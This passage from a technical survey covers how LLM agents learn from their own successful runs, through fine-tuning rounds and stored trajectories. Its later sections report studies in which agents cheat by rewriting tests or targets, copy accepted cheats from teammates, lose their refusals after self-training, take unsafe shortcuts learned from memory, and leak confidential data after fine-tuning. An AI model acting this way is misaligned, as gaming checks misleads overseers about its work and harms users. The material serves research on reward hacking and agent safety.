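Accumulation helps in the bug-fixing example too. If each round replaces the previous data, the chance that two attempts at a task use different strategies falls from 42% to 10% after five rounds. If the rounds accumulate, it falls to 28% and then levels off at about 27%. Filtering for correctness can't preserve this variety, because it removes wrong runs without protecting rare correct ones. The drawback of accumulation is that the agent keeps training on runs from its weaker early versions.

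### Choices between rounds

Developers first have to decide which model to start each round of training from. STaR, ReST-EM and the game-generation loop go back to the original model each round, while Qi and colleagues continue from the latest one. After a restart, the new agent depends on earlier rounds only through the dataset, so developers can delete a bad batch and retrain. Continuing takes less compute if the agent trains only on new runs, but any flaws from earlier rounds carry over. None of these studies compares the two approaches directly, but restarting is the safer default for supervised fine-tuning.

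Each original demonstration should stay in the dataset as an anchor, but only once, because extra copies lowered the clean-launch rate in the game experiments. Strozzi deliberately trained each round on that round's data alone, and coverage fell. This fits the theory of accumulation, but Strozzi's loop differs from the game-generation loop in many other ways.

A cap on examples per task stops easy tasks from dominating, but a small cap can also discard rare strategies. With two randomly chosen successful runs per task, the 30% strategy is missing 49% of the time. With 16, it is missing only 0.3% of the time. It is therefore better to collect many successful runs, group them by approach and keep a few from different groups. Developers can also change the tasks. The system in *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) measures where the agent is weakest and generates more tasks of that kind. On one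 benchmark, the agent was weakest after the first round at tasks with many write operations, so the second round included more of them, and the agent improved at them.

To decide when to stop, developers need to measure single-attempt success and coverage on the same held-out tasks, for both the current agent and the starting one. The $k$ for coverage should be several times the number of attempts the agent will get in use, since Strozzi's crossover did not show at 8 attempts but was clear at 64. If success has stopped rising by more than the noise, further rounds mostly use up compute, as on SearchQA, where ten rounds of Retrospective Self-Distillation gained only about three points. If success is still rising while coverage falls, another round is worth running for an agent that will get one attempt per task, but an earlier version may be better if the agent will get many attempts and a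 reliable check.

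## Reusing past trajectories as examples in the prompt

An agent can also imitate its past successes without any training. The system saves successful runs, retrieves the ones most similar to each new task, and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in the saved runs.

### Building and searching the store

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, tested a simple version with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Besides ALFWorld, they used InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database to answer a question, and Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make new ones. The procedure is as follows:

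1. Start the store with a few successful runs supplied by people: 18 for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft.
2. Let the agent attempt the training tasks. After each success, save the goal and every observation, piece of reasoning and action. Discard the failures.
3. On a new task, search the store again before every decision, using the goal and the agent's latest reasoning. On ALFWorld, where the agent first writes a plan, the search uses the plan too.
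4. Take the $k$ most similar runs, with $k = 6$ on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL and 10 on Wordcraft. From each run, copy about five steps around the one that best matches the current situation into the prompt.

To measure similarity, a small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the current task $x$ and a stored run $\tau$ is the average over the texts compared:

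$$\text{sim}(x, \tau) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{e(x_k)\cdot e(\tau_k)}{\|e(x_k)\|\,\|e(\tau_k)\|},$$

where $K$ is the set of texts (such as goal and plan) and $e$ gives the embedding. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The figures below are success rates in per cent on tasks that the agent had not attempted while it was filling the store.

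| What the store holds | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the runs supplied by people | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All the agent's successes as well | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| The same, after selecting among whole stores | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| The same, after selecting single runs | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |

Simply accumulating successes improved performance on all three benchmarks. On ALFWorld, it helped about as much as switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the supplied runs. Most of the gain came early, with the agent scoring 84% after 100 of the 3,500 ALFWorld training tasks. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new run less often, so each one matters less. The supplied runs also helped, since a Wordcraft agent that started without them hadn't caught up after 4,000 tasks.

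Results varied between repetitions of the same procedure, because an early success becomes an example for later attempts, which then tend to follow the same approach. Sarukkai and colleagues used this variation by filling five stores in parallel. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks attempted doubled, they replaced the worst store with a copy of the best, judged by success on the tasks since the last check.

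Their other form of selection scores each run by what happened when the agent used it as an example:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}.$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is how often it retrieved run $\tau$ during that task. A run that the agent retrieved six times in a task it solved and twice in a task it failed scores 0.75. For each training task, the developers keep only the highest-scoring run from the five stores. This can remove runs that succeeded despite a bad decision and would mislead an agent that copied them. A run can also score low just because the agent retrieved it for hard tasks, but comparing runs of the same training task should reduce that bias.

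Selecting individual runs helped most on Wordcraft, while selecting whole stores of runs added little by itself. Both methods need five times as many training attempts as simply accumulating runs, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

### How stored errors spread

An agent that copies the examples it retrieves also copies their mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents, also built on GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about medical records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network of devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

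| What the agent adds to its store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every run was worse than storing nothing. The strict check in the last row stands in for a careful human reviewer.

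Xiong and colleagues call the underlying tendency *experience-following*: the more closely a retrieved task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. Some of this correlation would appear without copying, since similar tasks tend to have similar answers. A test on the driving agent gives better evidence of copying. When the researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones, the agent immediately did better. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every run or relied on the language model's check, but closed when it used the strict check.

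Errors spread because the agent can retrieve a wrong run, repeat its mistake and store the result, which it may then retrieve for a later task. A stored mistake can affect the next task, whereas a model trained in rounds passes on its mistakes only at the next round of training. Because the agent tends to repeat what it retrieves, an attacker who plants records in the store can steer it.

The medical agent shows that even a poor filter can be worth having. Its language-model check accepted a run whenever the agent signaled that it had finished, which let in about 1,780 runs. The agent solved only 31% of its 2,392 tasks, so at most about 42% of the accepted runs can have been correct, yet its success rate was nearly twice that of the agent that stored nothing. By the same calculation, up to 76% of the driving agent's accepted runs could have been correct, but its success rate fell. One possible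 reason is that the driving agent retrieves only one example, so nothing offsets a bad one, while the medical agent retrieves four.

Deleting records can also help. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. With the strict check, this shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and changed success rates by at most 1.5 points. Another rule removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. It raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on medical records, from 50.9% to 51.8% on driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Many of the deleted records came from tasks that resembled the new ones but needed different outputs.

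The second rule works only as well as the check used to judge the results. When the language model judged them, the rule lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks.

### Full runs and written summaries

Whole runs take up a lot of the prompt, so many systems store short written lessons instead of the runs or alongside them. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use either kind of experience by tampering with it and measuring the change in success. The researchers emptied the stored runs, shuffled their steps, or swapped in runs of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled parts of them, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols. The tests covered four memory systems and nine benchmarks.

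Tampering with full runs usually lowered performance much more than tampering with summaries. In a system for teams of agents, Qwen3-235B solved 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. It solved 47.8% when the researchers replaced the supplied runs with unrelated ones, but 77.6% when they replaced the summaries with symbols. GPT-5.2 dropped from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the steps of the runs it had collected itself.

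The full runs might have overshadowed the summaries, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only written lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. The benefit therefore seems to come less from the lessons' content than from having some text in that place, which is hard to explain.

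These tests measure how much an agent depends on the material in its prompt, not how well it uses it. An agent that does badly with unrelated runs in its prompt is following examples it should ignore. Full runs also show the agent how to phrase its commands, which a summary may not do. The garbled summaries kept most of their words, so an agent could still have understood them. The result with symbols is stronger evidence, because a useful summary should help more than meaningless symbols.

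Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. Many summaries are too vague to guide an action. Models also give the summaries little weight, according to an analysis of how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output. On some tasks, the model already knows enough without them. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, tampering with full runs made little difference either.

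Summaries can still change what an agent does, sometimes for the worse. In one WebArena task, a customer wanted to know the refund amount for a cancelled order. The agent followed a stored lesson not to open an order's details when the total was already visible, so it answered from the list of orders and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the details and answered correctly.

### Lessons written from luck

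An agent trained on its successes can learn to repeat gambles that succeeded by luck, and one that writes lessons can also draw the wrong conclusion from bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often this happens with 11 current models. Each of its 256 invented scenarios included a routine job, two tools for doing it, and a log of the tools' past results. In one, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145.

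A model read a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. Using ReasoningBank's instructions, the model wrote a lesson from that run. In a fresh session, the same model read the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first next time. For comparison, in other sessions it read an irrelevant note, or a lesson written from a run in which the better tool had succeeded.

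The models named the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the unlucky failure and 0.4% of the time with either alternative, even though every session included the same log. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before running the experiment, which makes this result more credible than most in this area.

The effect depended on the circumstances:

- **Model.** Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.
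- **What the log said.** The effect was about 18 points when the log didn't say whether failures were independent and 4 points when it said that they were. Without that statement, switching tools is not clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could be a sign of a fault.
- **The last result.** When the session reported a success of the better tool instead of the failure, the same lesson led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.
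- **The kind of luck.** Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. The models named the worse tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

ReasoningBank's instructions may be partly responsible. After a failure, they direct the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. In several examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and the model applied this to the first choice of the next run.

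The rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when three sentences were added telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. It fell to 3.1% when the writer got the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to change nothing. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Nakayashiki didn't test whether these changes would stop a model from learning that a tool really had broken.

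These lessons changed decisions more than the summaries in the tampering experiments usually did, possibly because they applied directly to a choice between two tools and the models had just read about a failure that seemed to confirm them. But the experiment covers only one lesson and one choice, so it doesn't show how often luck misleads an agent in practice.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

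One remedy is to treat each lesson as a hypothesis and try to refute it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each lesson in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check whether it did. For example, a lesson about booking flights might apply only to round trips, where the agent should fill in both dates before searching.

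The agent then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks, and the system compares its results with and without it. To enter the store, a lesson has to:

- raise the average score by at least 3 points on 8 tasks where it should help;
- fail on no more than 5% of 16 tasks chosen to expose it, such as ones that look similar but need different behaviour;
- lower the average score by no more than 1 point on 16 tasks that the agent already solves.

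With the standard 16 tasks, one failure is already 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass the second test without a single failure. If a lesson helps but applies too broadly, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and tests it again.

In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed every test. A system that checked only for improvement would also have stored another 101, which helped on the first set of tasks but failed the other tests. These 101 lessons went wrong on 23% of the tasks chosen to expose them.

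Tang and colleagues call a stored lesson harmful if it lowers performance on held-out tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6% of the lessons stored by the full method were harmful. The share was 10.6% without the second test and 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of the benchmark's own checks. With the same model, 7.9% of lessons were harmful in ACE, an earlier method that keeps revising a written playbook. The second test had a smaller effect on success, as the agent solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks with the full method and 37.4% without the test.

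Testing takes many extra runs, and it requires a reliable check. The best-performing settings typically needed 20 to 40 checks per candidate, which at this acceptance rate comes to roughly 70 to 150 for each lesson stored. Chance is a problem here too. Suppose a lesson has no effect at all, and the agent solves each of the 16 tasks in the second test 84% of the time. The probability that no task goes from a pass without the lesson to a failure with it is

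$$(1 - 0.84 \times 0.16)^{16} \approx 10\%.$$

In such a noisy environment, the test would reject most good lessons along with the bad ones. Using the same random seeds for both runs reduces this problem where the environment allows it.

### Prompt or weights

The same successful runs can serve as examples in the prompt or as training data. Sarukkai and colleagues compared the two uses by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on their best trajectory store for each benchmark. Fine-tuning did slightly better on ALFWorld (96% against 93%) and Wordcraft (74% against 69%), and slightly worse on InterCode-SQL (79% against 82%). In Retrospective Self-Distillation, training did better on ALFWorld, but the untrained 14B model with notes in its prompt did better on SearchQA. Neither approach clearly raises success rates more, so the choice depends mostly on practical differences.

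Developers can quickly delete a bad record used as an example in the prompt, whereas removing its influence from the weights usually means going back to an earlier model and training again. But deleting the record doesn't remove later runs in which the agent copied it and stored the result. To find those runs, developers need a log of which records the agent retrieved for each run. The system of Tang and colleagues keeps the test results of every stored lesson and stops using lessons that later fail too often. Without this monitoring, the share of uses in which a stored lesson failed to have its expected effect rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

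A store is also easier to inspect than weights because anyone can read it, but reading a record doesn't show how the agent will use it. In Nakayashiki's experiment, 67% of the lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after an unlucky failure named the worse tool, yet the model never chose that tool. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named it, but Grok chose it 10.5% of the time. Running the agent with and without a record is a surer way to learn the record's effect, and this is far easier when the record is in the prompt than when it has been trained into the weights.

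Examples in the prompt add to the cost of every task. In the ALFWorld system, the agent can take up to 30 steps and calls the model twice per step, with six excerpts in each prompt. If each excerpt is 300 tokens long, the examples add as many as 108,000 tokens to a single task. Fine-tuning has an upfront cost but adds nothing to later prompts, so it becomes cheaper once the agent has done enough tasks.

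For new tasks, retrieval works well if the store holds a similar trajectory and the agent can tell real similarity from superficial similarity. Retrieval also adapts quickly when the kind of task changes. When Xiong and colleagues grouped the medical and driving tasks so that the kind of task changed partway through, success stayed close to its level on mixed tasks, because new successes entered the store as the agent worked. Fine-tuning can combine what many runs have in common, and the agent doesn't have to find the right run, but it learns about a new kind of task only at the next round of training. When the model is replaced, the new one can use the same store, whereas fine-tuning has to start again.

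## Errors, cheating and unsafe habits copied from the demonstrations

Cloning copies everything in a successful run, including the demonstrator's habits and coincidences that had nothing to do with the success. Masking deals with bad steps that raise an error or that a critic recognises. Other flaws are harder to catch because they occur in steps that look right.

### Causal confusion

A model trained to imitate a demonstrator can predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, but if the dashboard is covered during training, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both versions fit the recordings well,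 but only the one trained with the dashboard covered can drive.

Suppose a recording has 6,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times, and a brake light turns on and off one frame after the brake. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 40 errors and an accuracy of 99.3%. When it drives the car, the network never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked. More recordings help slowly, since only those 40 frames train the network to use its view of the road.

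de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to what the clone sees. Clones with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. That combination is the telltale sign: extra information improves the clone's predictions and worsens its behaviour. Developers can see it only by letting the agent act.

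As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy that works with any subset of the inputs, tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. On two control tasks, this closed most of the gap within tens of attempts. A version that queries the expert instead of using the reward needed far fewer queries than DAgger. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that the researchers had planted the misleading input themselves in simplified environments. The method also works less well when it can't switch inputs off one by one. The problem is still open in robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. The only general remedy, it says, is to query an expert as DAgger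 does, which is expensive.

Language-model agents pick up false cues as well. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned through reinforcement learning to search the web for factual questions and to run Python for mathematics. The factual questions also carried an irrelevant marker. When the researchers added the marker to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. Cloning could teach the same false rule, because every run with the right tool would pass the filter. An easy way to test for this is to add a suspected cue to a task where it doesn't belong.

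Stored runs can mislead an agent even if it isn't trained on them. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from heating tasks in ALFWorld. The agent retrieves past runs that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right move, so the agent comes to treat the word in its memory as a reason to go there. On tasks built around such coincidences, Qwen3.6-27B followed the false cue 7% to 16% of the time without a memory and 33% to 62% of the time with a memory system called A-Mem. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since an agent without a memory has no stored cue to follow. A-Mem also raised the model's accuracy on ordinary ALFWorld tasks from 52% to 76%. The paper's remedy removes from each record's embedding whatever it shares with other records from the same context. This made agents follow false cues less often without lowering their accuracy on ordinary tasks.

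### Runs that pass by cheating

Some demonstrations pass the check because the demonstrator cheated. The teacher model behind *SWE-Lego* sometimes searched a project's version history for the developers' fix, and these searches are easy to see in the transcript. To prevent this, the researchers deleted all later changes from the history, or the whole history where they had inserted the bug themselves. In a trial of 100 tasks, the number of usable runs then fell from 31 to 30. The researchers also discarded about 500 low-quality passing runs, such as those that edited the tests, and the student's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, or three tasks in 500.

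A little cheating in the data can matter a great deal if reinforcement learning follows, even if it hardly seems to matter judging by these scores. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that measures cheating exactly. The model has to combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file for the solution and one with the test, and it can edit both. A run *passes* if the test, as the model leaves it, returns true. It *solves* the problem if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers, which the researchers check separately. A run that passes without solving the problem counts as cheating. For example, the model might rewrite the test to accept anything, or change the target to a number it can reach.

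The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 runs that passed, but o4-mini had cheated in about 190 of them (1.2%).

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on the filtered runs before the same reinforcement learning. Straight after fine-tuning, these models hardly ever cheated, so a test at that point would have found nothing. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%, and both models became worse at solving the problems honestly. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. The cheating rate of Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero,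 and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Selection can explain the growth. A cheat always passes and honest work sometimes fails, so training on passing runs makes cheating more common. Suppose an agent cheats on 1% of its attempts, while its honest attempts pass half the time and don't improve. By the formula for repeated rounds, $\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,p^k$, the odds of cheating double each round, so cheats make up 56% of attempts after seven rounds and 91% after ten. If the agent can't solve a task honestly, every passing run is a cheat, so a single exact round makes it cheat on every attempt at that task.

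The share of cheats in the data seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the training set at 2,000 runs and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. With 5%, or 100 cheats, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time. It had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many cheats.

The models also appear to have copied o4-mini's method of cheating. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, models instead cheated by writing the answers to the visible tests into their code. A judging model classed 38% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions there as cheats, up from 3% before any of this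 training.

Khalifa and colleagues tried four countermeasures on this model, and each kept cheating below 20%:

- **Forbidding it in the prompt** damaged honest work. The model ended up solving about 40% of problems with a mild instruction and none with a strict one.
- **Inoculation prompting** tells the model to cheat during training and drops the instruction afterwards. It almost eliminated cheating in use, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered.
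- **A penalty for cheating** let the model keep improving. The largest penalty also lowered the HumanEval figure from 38% to 15%.
- **Removing the cheats before fine-tuning** worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems.

Removing cheats requires a better check than the one that missed them. In this environment, comparing the edited files with the originals is enough, because every cheat changes the test, the numbers or the target. These tasks all took a single turn, and cheats in long agent runs can be much harder to find. Removing cheats from the data wouldn't close the loophole that two models found for themselves, and a model can misbehave even after developers have removed every visible cheat.

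### Cheating copied from other agents

An agent can copy a cheat without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special handling of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

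Most of Vaid's experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
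| A cheat, with no label and no statement | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with no statement | 81% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the statement | 88% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, plus the statement | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Vaid's main explanation is that acceptance acts as permission, and a statement of acceptance alone was enough to make 44% of agents cheat. But 64% cheated after seeing an example with no sign of approval, so agents also seem to copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass. An agent that retrieves its past successes is in much the same position as the agents whose record presented an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt. Of those agents, 72 of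 84 cheated, compared with all 84 when the record presented the cheat as a teammate's.

The habit mostly stayed within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

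Every model had fixed weights, so Vaid's experiments don't show whether cheating would persist after training or what happens when an accepted cheat enters a training set. By design, honest code always fails the faulty test, so a filter that relied on that test would keep only cheats.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That resistance may not extend to other versions or settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on small open-weight models could induce cheating in stronger closed ones. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

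This kind of cheating shows up as code that refers to particular test inputs. Vaid used an automatic detector to flag it. After one revision of the detector, language models that read the code without knowing the experimental condition judged at least 99% of the flagged submissions to be real cheats. Warnings helped if they came early. A chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test cut cheating from 64% to 21% when the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work, but didn't test this. It is also not known whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

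### Unsafe habits from self-training and memory

An agent can also become less safe even when its training data contain no cheating or harmful content. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour *misevolution* in their paper *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and learns to solve them by reinforcement learning. The first three columns below give the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

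| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of four or five points in one model could be due to chance, but SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 and shows the same decline. SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets its own training tasks, completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases after self-training, up from 39.5%. It had stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

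In the one direct comparison, imitation reduced safety more than reinforcement learning did. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions from the 7B coder's self-training and fine-tuned the original model on them. Its rate of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, whereas reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5%. They found nothing harmful in the data and suspect that the pressure to do well at the task overwrites shallow safety training. The absence of refusals may also matter, since every example shows the model doing what it was asked. Developers can check for this by counting the refusals in the data.

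To repair the damage, the researchers trained the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%. The gain is only 13 responses out of 400, which is weak evidence that the repair works.

Memory can make a much larger model less safe without changing its weights. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repair and wrote down strategies from its runs. With these strategies in its prompt, it solved 60% of 50 sampled repair tasks, up from 46%. But it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

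An agent can also learn from its memory that a bad shortcut earns good ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases with histories in which such a shortcut had worked. In one case, an agent refunded a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy, because refunds had earned high ratings. In one run through the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an unsafe shortcut in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. No model did so without the histories. The histories were designed to encourage shortcuts, so the counts don't show how often this happens in practice. But a simulated service agent developed the same habit by itself after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Developers can look for this flaw by checking whether one action has high ratings in the agent's memory regardless of what the customer asked for.

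Shao and colleagues reduced both problems by telling the agents to treat memories as references and to decide for themselves. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average across models. The repair agent still solved 60% of its sample. The researchers also recommend testing each updated agent for safety before it goes into use and keeping an earlier version ready to restore. They didn't measure how well these precautions work, but ordinary safety benchmarks revealed the declines in refusals.

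## Traits that carry over from demonstrations that look clean

Removing the cheats worked in Countdown-Code, where a simple comparison of files could find every one. But in several recent experiments, models acquired a harmful or dishonest trait even after researchers had deleted every example of that behaviour from the training set.

### Honest solutions written under a cheating prompt

A filter checks what the demonstrator did, but the demonstrator's instructions also affect what it writes. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which a model cheated more after its developers removed such instructions from the training data.

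In that case study, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and their tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. A system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. With this prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its attempts. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed the few remaining cheats with a judging model and by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it.

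They then fine-tuned the same model on these solutions. The model cheated less than before when they left the system prompt in the training data. When they deleted the prompt, it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, nearly as often as a model trained only on cheats with the prompt left in.

The solutions were honest, but the reasoning behind them was not entirely innocent. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Training could have made such thoughts more common, and on a new problem they might lead to cheating. Suppose that an untrained model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts, and that it cheats in 40% of those attempts and 2% of the rest. Its overall cheating rate is 5.8%. If training raises the share of attempts with such thoughts to 32% and changes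 nothing else, the rate rises to 14.2%. But training also shows the model examples where these thoughts are followed by honest code, which makes cheating after them less likely. In this example, overall cheating falls only if that effect brings the 40% rate below about 14%.

The results for other models fit this account. Training on the same 146 solutions without the prompt raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated a lot and so had more to learn from honest endings. Still, every model cheated more after training without the prompt than after training with it. The researchers didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have shown whether anything besides the reasoning carried the trait.

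### Agent runs with the harmful steps removed

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, used agent runs that contained only tool calls and their results, with no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 runs in which an agent does an ordinary job but also takes some harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or opening files without permission. Gemini then removed the harmful steps to make a second dataset. For comparison, it also wrote runs for the same tasks that were harmless from the start.

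Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and tested the resulting models on Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite, a set of fictional workplace scenarios. The figures show how often each model leaked confidential information in 1,000 attempts at one scenario.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
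| Harmless runs written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Gemini's harmful runs, complete | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made practically no difference. Training on runs that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start produced about half of the increase over the untrained model, so much of the damage came from fine-tuning on this kind of data, whether or not the runs were originally harmful. The remaining nine points are the difference between training on those runs and training on runs that Gemini wrote as harmful and that were then cleaned.

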